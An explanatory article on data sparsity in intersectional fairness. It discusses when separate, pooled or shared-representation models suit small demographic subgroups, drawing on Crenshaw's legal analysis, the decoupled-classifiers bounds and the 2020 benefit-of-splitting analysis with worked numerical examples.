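# Data sparsity in intersectional fairness: separate and shared models for small demographic subgroups

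## How adding demographic attributes shrinks the data for each subgroup

Intersectional fairness is the study of how predictive models treat people who belong to several demographic groups at once, such as Black women or older immigrants. A model that predicts who will repay a loan or need surgery, for example, may be less accurate for some groups than for others. A sensitive attribute is a recorded characteristic, such as race, gender or age, on which unequal treatment is a concern. People with the same values for several sensitive attributes form a subgroup, and the larger groups that contain it are its parent groups. Black people and women, for example, are both parent groups of Black women. Each added attribute leaves fewer people in each subgroup, and a model trained on very few people is unreliable. Developers therefore have to decide when to train a separate model for a subgroup and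 when to include data from everyone else.

The idea of intersectionality comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In a 1976 case, five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a layoff based on seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had long employed women, all of them white. It directed the race claim to a different lawsuit and refused to consider the two claims together. The judge worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw argued that a court that considers race and sex separately will miss harm specific to Black women.

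Statistical checks have the same weakness. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a toy example with a population split evenly among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model approves all the Black men and all the white women, and nobody else. It approves 50% of each gender and 50% of each race, so it passes separate fairness checks on gender and race. The checks miss the disparity between subgroups because a parent group's approval rate is an average, in which high and low subgroup rates cancel out. Kearns and colleagues also found violations of this kind when they applied standard methods to real data. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, list later examples, including some in generative language models.

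### Overfitting and the three designs

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person, called features, into a prediction. An algorithm fits the rule to training data, which are records of people whose outcomes the developers already know. Developers then judge the rule by its error on new people. A rule can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of a small sample and so does very well on its training data but badly on everyone else. For example, a linear model with 30 features has 31 numbers to set, one weight per feature and a constant. If the training data hold only five people, infinitely many settings will usually reproduce all five outcomes exactly, and nothing in the data favors one over another. Most of those settings will be wrong about a sixth person. Learning theory provides formal bounds on the error on new people, and these bounds tighten as the sample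 grows.

One of three designs for handling sparse subgroup data is to train a separate model for each group. These models are also called decoupled or split classifiers. Each model can suit its own group, but it has only that group's records to learn from.

A pooled model is trained on data from every group. It is group-blind if it does not see the sensitive attribute and coupled if it does. It has plenty of data, but most of the data describe the majority. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) gives an extreme example in which the most accurate linear rule that ignores group membership classifies every member of the majority correctly and every member of the minority incorrectly.

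The remaining design is a shared representation, in which a model learns features from all groups' data and uses them to predict for each group. In a neural network, the early layers condense the raw inputs into a smaller set of derived features, and a small final part, the output head, turns those into a prediction. Developers can train one head per group on top of common layers. If the common layers condense 30 inputs into three derived features, a linear head has four parameters to fit, compared with 31 for a separate linear model. The risk is that the derived features, which mostly reflect the larger groups, may not be the ones that matter for the small group.

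*Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) simulates one group of 300 people and one of 100, with 30 features and true rules that differ between the groups in three coefficients. Separate models predicted well for the larger group and poorly for the smaller one. A pooled model with a marker for group membership also did poorly on the smaller group, because the marker shifts all predictions for a group by the same amount but leaves the feature weights the same for both groups. The simulated groups do not represent combinations of attributes.

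Later work found a similar pattern in real subgroups. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to give similar predictions across combinations of attributes, then sorted the subgroups by size. The models stayed fair to large subgroups throughout, but fairness to small ones was not assured, even when the training procedure covered them.

### Counting the subgroups

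Each added demographic attribute divides the same number of people among more possible subgroups. The number of possible subgroups is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. Two genders and five racial categories make 10 subgroups. Adding four age bands makes 40, and adding US or non-US nationality makes 80. If every attribute has two values, *q* attributes make 2 to the power *q* subgroups, which is why *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the growth as exponential.

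Nine demographic attributes, five with two values each and four with three, produce 2,592 subgroups. If 10,000 people were spread evenly across them, each subgroup would have about 3.9 people. Any uneven spread would leave the smallest subgroup with even fewer. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that intersectional groups tend to be small, which makes it statistically hard to verify that a model treats them fairly.

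Real populations are not divided evenly among demographic groups. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 10% of a population, women 50% and people with a certain disability 5%, and that these characteristics are independent. Out of 10,000 people, 1,000 belong to the minority, 500 of those are women, and 25 of those women have the disability. This number grows only in proportion to the full dataset, so a researcher would need records on 400,000 people to find 1,000 such women. If the disability were twice as common among women in the minority as in the whole population, a dataset of 10,000 people would still include only 50 of them.

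Kearns and colleagues are less concerned about the number of groups. They point out that with *d* attributes, a researcher can estimate a statistic for all 2^*d* groups to within an error ε from a dataset whose size is of the order of *d*/ε². Going from 10 attributes to 20 multiplies the number of groups by about a thousand but only doubles the data required. This holds for quantities averaged over the whole population, such as their fairness measure, which multiplies the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. The 25 women above have a share of 0.0025, so the measure cannot exceed 0.0025 for them even if the model turns down every one. Gohar and Cheng object to the measure for this reason. A model that has to predict well for those women has only 25 records of them to learn from, however large the rest of the dataset is.

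### Counts in real datasets

In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), Foulds, Islam and colleagues counted the people in each group of the UCI Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. All the counts below come from that dataset.

| Attributes combined | Median group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
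| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

Gender and nationality (US or non-US) each have two values here. Adding nationality would halve the groups if people divided evenly, but the smallest group shrinks almost tenfold because most people in the data have US nationality. Adding race then shrinks the smallest group from 963 to 5. With only two genders, the median group size is the midpoint between the two, so doubling it gives a total of 29,438 people in the first row, well short of the 48,842 in the full dataset. If those people were divided equally among the twenty groups formed by all three attributes, each group would have about 1,470 members. The actual median is 172, so a few very large groups hold most of the data.

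Adding values to an attribute shrinks subgroups just as adding attributes does. In the published version of the study, Foulds and colleagues replaced the two nationality values with all 40 in the data, which makes up to 400 subgroups, and compared the share of high earners in each subgroup's training data with the share in its test data. Using the training share as the prediction is about the simplest separate model possible. On a distance measure where 0 means perfect agreement, the average mismatch rose from 0.039 with two nationality values to 0.236 with 40. Some of that rise must come from noise in the test groups, which had also become tiny. A statistical model that based each subgroup's estimate partly on the general patterns for gender, race and nationality cut the mismatch to 0.119. Simply moving every subgroup's rate towards 50% did almost as well, at 0.122.

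Kim and colleagues used an even sparser dataset, with 1,994 rows and 18 two-valued attributes, which give 262,144 possible subgroups. Only 1,180 of these contain any rows, and 1,175 of those hold at most 1% of the data, or 19 rows. Each row describes a US community, so these are subgroups of places. When they coded the Adult data with four two-valued attributes, all 16 subgroups were occupied and only two fell below 1%. Subgroup size therefore depends heavily on how coarsely a researcher codes the attributes, and coarser coding produces larger groups by merging people who may have little in common.

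Positive cases, meaning people who have the outcome the model predicts, are even scarcer. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives counts for the Adult data with race, sex, four age bands and two nationality values, and with only 10% of the records in the training set. That leaves 4,522 people and 228 subgroups, or 19.9 people per subgroup, of whom 4.9 earn more than $50,000. The figure of 19.9 somewhat understates the average subgroup size because the subgroups overlap. A Black woman, for example, counts among both women and Black women, and in up to 15 subgroups in total. The share of positive cases, about one in four, is more reliable. Larger datasets and fewer attributes ease the shortage considerably. By the same calculation, a health insurance dataset in the paper, with 25,000 people in training and three attributes, has about 352 people and 104 positive cases per subgroup.

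### Training, choosing and testing

Developers divide a subgroup's records into three sets, for training models, choosing between them (validation) and testing the chosen model. Kim and colleagues split most of their datasets 60/20/20. With that split, the 25 women in the earlier example would provide 15 records for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing. If a quarter of the women are positive cases, as in the Adult data, the three sets would contain about four, one and one positive cases.

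With five people in the validation set, accuracy for the subgroup moves in steps of 20 percentage points, and a single person can decide which model looks best. There is also roughly a one-in-four chance that none of the five is a positive case, which would make it impossible to estimate how often a model misses positive cases. A developer comparing a separate model with a pooled one for this subgroup is therefore short of data for the comparison as well as for training. Test scores for the subgroup are equally uncertain. In clinical prediction, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that statistical power to detect differences fell sharply as subgroups became more specific, because combining attributes quickly reduces the number of patients both with and without the outcome.

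Small subgroups have caused the same problem in court. Crenshaw describes a 1983 case in which Moore, a Black woman, accused Hughes Helicopters of discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could rely only on statistics about Black women. Black women were two short of their expected number among supervisors, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such a small gap.

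Most fairness research has studied larger groups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, examined 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms. Sixteen of the algorithms could handle attributes with more than two values, and only seven papers reported results for more than one kind of attribute. Four years later, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* still described public benchmarks with several sensitive attributes as scarce. Much of the experimental evidence on separate and pooled models therefore comes from comparisons such as men against women, where the smaller group can have thousands of members.

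## Separate models that borrow data from other groups: the 2017 decoupling study

A shared model performs worst when the same fact about a person predicts opposite outcomes in different groups. To address this problem, *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a separate model for each group and letting small groups borrow data from the rest. The 2017 version, *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, includes the proofs. The method works for any division of people into non-overlapping groups, so a developer could apply it to combinations of race and gender, but the experiments covered only two groups at a time, formed by a single attribute.

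### One weight for two groups

The opening example has two groups and one useful feature, which can be positive or negative. People in the majority group have the outcome if and only if their value is positive, while people in the minority group have it if and only if their value is negative. A linear rule predicts the outcome if its weighted total is above zero, so a positive weight on the feature suits the majority. The group-blind rule described earlier therefore misclassifies everyone in the minority.

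Adding a marker for group membership does not solve the problem, because the feature still has a single weight, which cannot be positive for one group and negative for the other. A separate linear rule for each group makes no mistakes, but Dwork and colleagues point out that no single linear rule can be more than 50% accurate on both groups at once.

### The cost of coupling

The example leads to a general measure, the cost of coupling. Take a family of models, such as all linear rules, and some population. Find the lowest average error that a single model from the family can achieve when it sees group membership. Then find the lowest average error when each group has its own model from the same family. The cost of coupling is the gap between the two in whichever population makes that gap largest:

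cost of coupling = max over populations of (lowest error with one shared model − lowest error with one model per group)

The cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for linear regression, which predicts a number and is scored by squared error, for linear rules that predict yes or no, and for decision trees of limited size. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions, and each path through them ends in a prediction, called a leaf.

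The proof for the linear models uses four kinds of people in equal numbers. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has a feature equal to 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 if exactly one of these two values is 1. The outcome equals the feature in group 0 and is the opposite in group 1, so separate linear models predict perfectly. No single linear rule is right about all four kinds of people, so any such rule is wrong about at least a quarter of the population. The best single linear regression predicts one half for everyone, with a squared error of 1/4.

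Decision trees have a cost of coupling only when their size is limited, because a large enough tree can split on group membership and then treat each group separately. In the proof, the outcome depends on whether there is an odd number of 1s among the group marker and *s* other yes/no features. A tree needs 2^*s* leaves to compute this for one group and twice as many for both. A shared tree with only 2^*s* leaves can do no better than chance for at least half of the population, so it is wrong for at least a quarter.

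In these populations, any shared model leaves some group with an error at least 0.25 higher than it could have had with another model from the same family. The proof constructs the populations for this purpose, so the result does not show how often gaps near this size occur in real ones. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) later compared separate models with group-blind ones on a given population instead of the worst possible one.

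The cost of coupling also assumes that the developer can find the best model in the family, which takes a great deal of data in practice. Dwork and colleagues note that separate linear models are equivalent to one linear model with an extra term for every pairing of group and feature. These extra terms are hard to estimate for small groups. With 30 features and 10 subgroups, a shared linear model with a separate constant for each subgroup has 40 numbers to estimate, while ten separate models have 310 in total.

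### Choosing one model per group

A developer could simply train the most accurate model for each group and stop there. That would ignore how the groups compare, for example whether the models approve similar numbers of men and women. In the decoupling algorithm, the developer first writes down a joint loss, a single score that can combine errors with differences between groups. The algorithm then chooses the models together:

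1. Split the training data by group.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on each group to produce a set of candidate models. Each candidate approves a different number of people and is the most accurate model that approves that number.
3. Record how many people each candidate approves and how many errors it makes.
4. Calculate the joint loss for every combination of one candidate per group, and keep the combination with the lowest.

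Suppose there are two groups of 100 people each. In group A, the best candidate classifier that approves 40 people makes 10 errors, and the best one that approves 30 makes 14. In group B, the best candidate that approves 20 people makes 12 errors, and the best one that approves 30 makes 16. If the joint loss counts only errors, the algorithm picks the classifiers that approve 40 people in A and 20 in B, with 22 errors in total. If the joint loss requires equal numbers of approvals, the algorithm might pick the classifiers that approve 30 people in each group, with 30 errors in total. A joint loss can also combine the two aims, giving a weight of λ to errors and 1 − λ to the difference in approvals.

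One candidate model for each number of approvals is enough because, once that number is fixed, wrong approvals and wrong rejections rise and fall together. Correcting a wrong approval frees a place for someone the model wrongly rejected. The most accurate candidate therefore makes the fewest mistakes of both kinds.

For this to work, the joint loss must never improve when a group's errors rise and its approvals stay the same. Dwork and colleagues call such a loss monotonic, and some plausible fairness scores are not. For example, a score might give a weight of 0.2 to the sum of two groups' error rates and 0.8 to the gap between them. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the score is 0.24. If the first group's error rate rises to 30%, the score falls to 0.12, so the developer would get a better score by making the model worse for that group. This can happen whenever the gap's weight is above one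 half.

Step 4 becomes difficult when there are many groups. A group of 100 people can have up to 101 candidates, so two such groups can have about 10,000 combinations and eight can have about 10^16. The authors guarantee a reasonable running time only when the number of groups is constant. The developer can avoid searching the combinations by deciding in advance how many people to approve in each group, because the learning algorithm then has only one target per group. The algorithm also estimates each candidate's error rate from that group's own members, so for a very small subgroup the choice among candidates is as noisy as the training.

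### Partial weight for other groups' data

To help small groups, Dwork and colleagues replace step 2 with transfer learning. Each group's model trains on everyone, but each person outside the group has a weight, θ (theta), between 0 and 1. At 0 the model trains only on the group's members, and at 1 outsiders count as much as members.

The best value of θ depends on the size of the group and on how similar the groups are. The measure of similarity is Δ (delta), an upper limit on how much one model's lead over another can differ between two groups. The limit applies to every pair of models in the family and every pair of groups. Suppose that model A misclassifies 10% of men and model B misclassifies 15%, so A leads by 5 points. Among women, A misclassifies 20% and B misclassifies 22%, so A leads by 2 points. The two leads differ by 3 points, so Δ must be at least 0.03.

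Higher error rates for women under both models do not by themselves affect Δ. If A led by 5 points in both groups, data on men would still be a good guide to the better model for women. In the example with opposite rules, Δ takes its largest possible value, 2, because the rule that is perfect for the majority is always wrong for the minority, and the reverse rule is always wrong for the majority and perfect for the minority.

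The mathematical result limits the excess error, which is how much worse the trained model is for the group than the best model in the family with the same number of approvals. Let *n* be the number of people in the group and *m* the number outside it. Let *L* be the logarithm of 2|*C*|/*d*, where |*C*| is the number of models in the family and *d* is the chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − *d*:

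excess error ≤ [ √(2(*n* + θ²*m*)*L*) + θ*m*Δ ] / (*n* + θ*m*)

The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, to limit how far a model's weighted error on the training data can stray from its true value. This limit holds for every model in the family at once, which is why the size of the family appears in *L*. Next, since the chosen model has the lowest weighted error on the training data, its true weighted error can exceed that of the best model by at most twice the limit, which gives the square root. Part of the weighted error comes from outsiders, so the last step translates their error into the group's own error. This adds at most Δ for each unit of outsiders' weight, which gives θ*m*Δ.

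Raising θ therefore reduces the noise that comes from having few people, but it increases the possible mismatch with the group. Lemma 4 of the 2017 version describes the best compromise. At its lowest, the bound is no higher than either of two simpler ones:

- training alone (θ = 0): √(2*L*/*n*)
- full pooling (θ = 1): √(2*L*/(*n* + *m*)) + Δ*m*/(*n* + *m*)

If the group has at least 2*L*/Δ² people, the best weight is 0, so outsiders' data should be left out no matter how much there is. Below that threshold, the best weight is strictly between 0 and 1, and the bound is lower than with either simpler choice. At the threshold, the bound for training alone equals Δ.

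The threshold has a precedent in earlier work on adapting a model from one kind of data to another. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues used Amazon reviews of other products to help train models to tell positive from negative clothing reviews. Their threshold also divides a constant by the square of a distance between the two kinds of data. For DVD reviews, the threshold was 3,130 clothing reviews. Above that number, the bound favors training on clothing reviews alone, even if the supply of DVD reviews is unlimited. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from the theory and adds that the extra data would then harm performance.

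### Working through the numbers

Setting *L* to 10 gives a sense of scale. This corresponds to a family of about 550 models and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 people and divides them evenly by attributes with two values each. The bounds for separate models with no borrowed data are:

| Two-valued attributes | Groups | People per group | Bound on excess error |
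|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 32 | about 313 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 128 | about 78 | 0.51 |

Every two extra attributes cut the groups to a quarter of their size and double the bound.

Now suppose that Δ is 0.1 and the group is part of the same 10,000 people. The threshold is then 2 × 10 / 0.01, or 2,000 people.

| People in the group | Bound, training alone | Bound, full pooling | Best weight for outsiders | Bound at the best weight |
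|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.144 | 0.30 | 0.143 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.25 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.19 | 0.123 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.100 |

The weights in the table come from minimizing the bound directly. The formula for the best weight in both versions of the paper seems to contain an error, since it gives a weight of almost 10 for the group of 100.

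For a group of 100, borrowing cuts the bound by about two thirds, but tuning the weight barely improves on full pooling. A carefully chosen weight matters more for groups of several hundred to a thousand, which have enough data to deserve extra weight but too little to train on alone. For a group of 2,000, full pooling gives a worse bound than training only on the group's own data. If a group is below the threshold, no amount of borrowed data can bring its bound below Δ, which is 0.1 here.

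All of these figures are upper limits on error. A bound of 0.45 means the model's error is very unlikely to be more than 45 percentage points above the best achievable. The actual gap may be far smaller, because the bound must hold for any data that satisfy the assumptions and for every model in the family at once.

The figures also depend heavily on *L*. A linear model with 31 adjustable 8-bit numbers belongs to a family of 256^31 models, which makes *L* about 176. The bound for a model trained only on a group of 100 people then rises to 1.87, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The threshold rises from 2,000 people to about 35,000. The formulas are more useful for comparing options than for forecasting accuracy. Blitzer and colleagues make a similar point about their own bounds, which resembled the real error curves in shape but were not meant to match their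 values.

### What the theory leaves open for subgroups

Nobody knows Δ in practice. It is a limit over every pair of models in the family, and estimating it for a small subgroup would take data that the subgroup lacks. It also has to cover every pair of groups, so splitting people more finely can raise it. Dwork and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by cross-validation, trying several weights and keeping the one that predicts best on records held out of training. For a subgroup of 25 people, that choice is based on a handful of records.

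The method also gives everyone outside the group the same weight. A model for Black women would count white men as much as Black men or white women, although the last two groups each share an attribute with Black women. Blitzer and colleagues had already proved a bound that allows a different weight for each source of data, so the theory does not require equal weights.

The guarantee for the complete algorithm, including the choice of one model per group, weakens as the number of groups grows, because the bound on excess error contains a term proportional to that number. With 10,000 people, the same family of models, a Δ of 0.1 and average error as the joint loss, the bound is about 0.84 for two equal groups. For eight it is above 2.5, which guarantees nothing because average error cannot exceed 1. Some of this looseness comes from the method of proof, but the theory does not establish that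 the algorithm works well for dozens of subgroups.

### The OpenML experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on datasets from OpenML, a public machine learning repository. They chose problems with at most 20 features and used linear regression on all of them. In each dataset, the first binary feature with at least 100 examples of each value stood in for the sensitive attribute. They scored models by averaging the two groups' squared errors, so both groups counted equally regardless of size.

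The study used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Within each training set, it used cross-validation again to choose, separately for each group, how much weight to give data from outside the group. The candidate weights were 0, 1/1,024, 1/512 and so on, doubling up to 1. The comparison models were a group-blind regression and a coupled regression that included the group marker as an input.

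Separate models with borrowed data did better than the alternatives on many datasets and worse on far fewer. Borrowing made a large difference on a number of datasets. Without it, coupled models clearly beat separate ones on a number of datasets, even though every group had at least 100 members. A weight of 0 on other groups' data means training alone and a weight of 1 means full pooling, so the method effectively chose how far to separate the models for each group and dataset. The experiment supports making that choice more strongly than it supports separate models in general.

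The size of the gains is hard to judge. The paper first gives the number of datasets as 47, then refers to 45 that remained after removing those that linear regression fits almost perfectly. The appendix lists 47 datasets without error rates. The main results are scatter plots with one point per dataset, and each point averages the two groups, so readers cannot see whether the smaller group gained.

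Most of the stand-in attributes were also unrelated to race or gender. Two of the 47 listed features are labeled "Sex", while others include the row of the white king and the top-left square of a game board. How useful one group's data is for another depends on how similar the groups are, and there is no reason to expect two groups defined by a game-board feature to be as similar as Black women and white women.

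The smallest groups in the experiment had 100 members, which is large for intersectional data. With 80 of those members in each training set, a group had about four for each of the 21 parameters in the largest regressions. A subgroup of 25 would have only 20 members in each training set, too few to determine those parameters. The experiment also never had more than two groups, so it could not show what happens when each added attribute multiplies the number of groups.

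Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that, with their approach, "it is not clear which intersectionalities to consider, or how far to subdivide". They also warn that group labels may be ambiguous, that a badly chosen joint loss could serve to discriminate, and that some jurisdictions prohibit using different models for protected groups in decisions such as hiring.

A smaller test involved a real attribute, gender. The researchers trained models to recognize images of people in suits, using features from an existing neural network, with 462 images of men in suits and only 44 of women. They suspected that a shared model would favor women dressed like the men in the data. The shared and separate models each ranked the ten women most likely to be wearing a suit. Eight women appeared on both lists, and one of the two picked only by the shared model was wearing a tuxedo. Both approaches were 94.5%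 accurate overall. The researchers call the result anecdotal. Their separate models for men and women were also not fully separate, since both used the same neural features and the same images of people without suits.

### Later evidence on borrowed data

Later studies have measured how much other groups' data help, and the answer varies by dataset and sometimes by group. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) trained pooled models on five datasets, varying the number of examples from each of two groups. They fitted a formula in which a group's error has three parts: one that shrinks as the group's own data grow, one that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and one that stays constant. For separate models, the second part is zero.

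For income prediction on the Adult census data, with people grouped by sex, error depended more on the total number of people than on the number from the same group. Results were similar for predicting book ratings and online course completion. In a photo-sorting task with animals as one group and vehicles as the other, data from one group had almost no effect on error for the other.

In a dataset of skin images, data from patients aged 55 and over improved predictions for younger patients, but data from younger patients did little for the older ones. Δ cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. The researchers caution that their estimates are rough, since many different values would fit their data. They also found that error for a group with little data could rise more steeply when the model was given group membership, probably because it had too few examples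 to learn the part specific to that group. Adding a group marker to a pooled model, the simplest form of separation, can therefore make predictions worse for a small group too.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2021) compared several methods on clinical data, including training on each subpopulation separately, and none consistently beat a standard model trained on all patients. Separate training did better on medical images in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025). Deep networks that learned both their features and their final predictions separately for each group were consistently more accurate for the worst-off group than a pooled network. Separating only the final predictions, on features not adapted to the group, could make that group worse off, as it did on one set of skin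 images.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, examined what determines whether a group needs its own data. They further trained models that had already learned from general data, using a fixed number of new examples and raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the new examples included any. A skin image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new examples included none from that source.

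A group's sensitivity to its share of the data was related to how far apart the model's internal features placed the two groups. It did not consistently depend on the usual explanatory factors, which were how rare the group had been in the original training, how badly the model had served it, and how unevenly its outcomes were distributed. Alloula and colleagues proved part of the link between features and sensitivity. They showed that if people with the same outcome have nearly the same features in both groups, retraining only the final layer on a different mix of groups cannot change either group's accuracy by much.

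This separation plays a role similar to Δ, but a developer can estimate it from an existing model before deciding which data to collect. However, the experiments divided people by one attribute at a time, and an estimate for a subgroup of 25 people would still be based on 25 records.

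## When separate models beat one shared model: the 2020 splitting analysis

The cost of coupling is a worst-case figure. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang and colleagues take the population as given and define the benefit-of-splitting, which scores each design by the group that fares worst:

benefit-of-splitting = worst group's loss under the best group-blind model − worst group's loss under the best separate models

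The loss is the average gap between the probability a model predicts for a person and the true probability for people in the same group with the same features. Suppose the best group-blind model has a loss of 0.12 for men and 0.18 for women, and the best separate models have losses of 0.10 and 0.13. The benefit is 0.18 − 0.13, or 0.05. If separate models helped only the men, the benefit would be zero.

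Every group counts equally, whatever its size. Wang and colleagues also define a version that averages over the whole population. In that version, the benefit cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population. The fairness measure from Kearns and colleagues has the same drawback.

The analysis compares separate models with a group-blind model because the law often requires one. In US lending, the common reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out different models for different groups, as Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. The benefit-of-splitting therefore measures what a developer loses by ignoring group membership, not the gain over a coupled model, which could match the separate models exactly if its complexity were unlimited.

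With unlimited data, the benefit of separate models is never negative, because each group could always use the group-blind model as its own. This also holds when both designs are limited to the same family of models, such as linear rules.

The argument no longer holds when the developer has to choose models using a limited number of records. A separate model for women that overfits a small sample might have a loss of 0.30 on new women. If the group-blind model's loss for women is 0.18 and women are the worst-off group under both designs, the benefit of splitting is −0.12.

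### Disagreement and overlap

When data are unlimited and any model is allowed, the benefit of separate models depends on two factors. One is disagreement, or how much the probability of the outcome differs between groups for people with the same features. The other is overlap, or how similar the groups' features are.

Consider a medical test with two results, low and high, and two groups, A and B. Members of A have the disease if and only if their result is high. Members of B follow either the same rule or the opposite one. The benefit-of-splitting in each case is:

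| Rule for B | Full overlap: half of each group has a high result | Little overlap: 10% of A and 90% of B have a high result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite to A | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If groups A and B follow the same labeling rule, a group-blind model can apply it to everyone, so separate models add nothing. If their rules are opposite and their feature distributions overlap fully, any prediction that is right for A is wrong for B. A group-blind model's losses on the two groups then add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or higher, while separate models make no mistakes.

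When the groups have opposite rules and overlap little, a low result usually means that the person belongs to A and a high result that they belong to B. Most people in both groups are then healthy, so a group-blind model that predicts no disease for anyone is wrong about only 10% of each group. If the groups did not overlap at all, separate models would have no benefit.

Real groups rarely follow opposite rules. If both groups have the same mix of features, the benefit of separate models is exactly half the average disagreement between their rules. For example, if people with the same features have a 30% risk in one group and a 50% risk in the other, the best compromise for a shared model is to predict 40%, which is 10 points off for both. More data or a more complex shared model cannot reduce this error, because the features do not reveal which group a person belongs to.

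For cases between these extremes, Wang and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the benefit of splitting. They measure overlap by the total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups have the same mix of features and 1 when they share none. In the case with opposite rules and little overlap, the distance is 0.8 and the true benefit is 0.1, while the limits are about 0.08 and 0.45. The limits can therefore be far apart when the groups partly overlap.

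The analysis covers two groups defined by one attribute. The authors say the results extend to more groups, but they do not work through combined attributes.

### How a richer model removes the benefit

A developer also has to choose a family of models, which can matter as much as the data. Wang and colleagues show this with a single numerical feature whose values follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread but different averages. People in the group with the lower average have the outcome if their value is above that average, while people in the other group have it if their value is below their own group's average.

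Suppose the developer allows only threshold models, which predict the outcome for everyone above or everyone below some value. Separate thresholds classify both groups perfectly, but a single threshold misclassifies at least half of one group, which is no better than predicting the outcome for everyone.

Now suppose the developer allows intervals, which predict the outcome for everyone between two values. One interval that runs from the lower group's average to the higher group's average is right about nearly everyone when the groups are far apart. Its only mistakes are people whose values lie beyond the other group's average. The benefit-of-splitting is then:

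| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Benefit with thresholds | Benefit with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00003 |

A shared model that uses an interval has only one more parameter than one that uses a threshold, but it removes nearly all the benefit of separate models once the group averages are a few standard deviations apart. When the averages are equal, the two groups have identical feature distributions and opposite labeling rules, so no group-blind model can help.

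### Forty datasets with plenty of data

Wang and colleagues tested the two-factor account on 40 datasets from OpenML. They prepared the data as in the decoupling study, using a binary feature as the sensitive attribute. Each group had between 8,000 and 10,000 records, which kept data scarcity from affecting the results.

The 2020 analysis used logistic regressions, which turn a weighted total of the features into a probability, and then repeated the experiment with decision trees seven levels deep. It approximated the best group-blind model by choosing the weight on each group's errors through five-fold cross-validation. It measured disagreement as how often the two separate models gave different predictions for the same record. It estimated overlap by training a small neural network to predict each person's group from the other features.

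The results matched the theory's firm predictions. Splitting helped little on every dataset where the separate models mostly agreed, and it helped a lot on the only two datasets with both high disagreement and high overlap.

The theory makes no firm prediction when both the rules and the features differ between groups, and here the benefit of splitting depended on the model family. All such datasets gained noticeably from splitting with logistic regression, but some gained little with decision trees. This fits the paper's conjecture that a richer model can serve both groups at once when their features differ.

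The experiment is weak evidence about demographic subgroups. As in the decoupling study, the stand-in attributes need not be demographic, and no dataset combined two of them. The results appear as colored points on a plot rather than as error rates. Because every group was large, the experiment does not show how separate models perform when one group is small.

### Large neural networks

The interval example suggests that large neural networks should have little to gain from splitting when groups' features differ. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of *k* units:

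benefit ≤ √(average squared disagreement) × √(1 − distance) + 2*wC*/√*k*

The distance is total variation, *w* is the width of the feature space, and *C* measures how sharply a particular group-blind blend of the two groups' own rules varies with the features. Quadrupling the number of units halves the last term but leaves the first unchanged, so in a very large network the limit depends almost entirely on disagreement and overlap. Additional features can only make groups easier to tell apart, so a large network with many inputs may follow different rules for different groups without receiving the group label.

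That limit applies to the best possible network, which training may not find. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studied training by comparing the gap in error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under separate models. The shared model could widen the gap even when the groups were the same size, and adding parameters did not always close it. Stopping training early or adjusting the penalty on large weights could reduce the problem.

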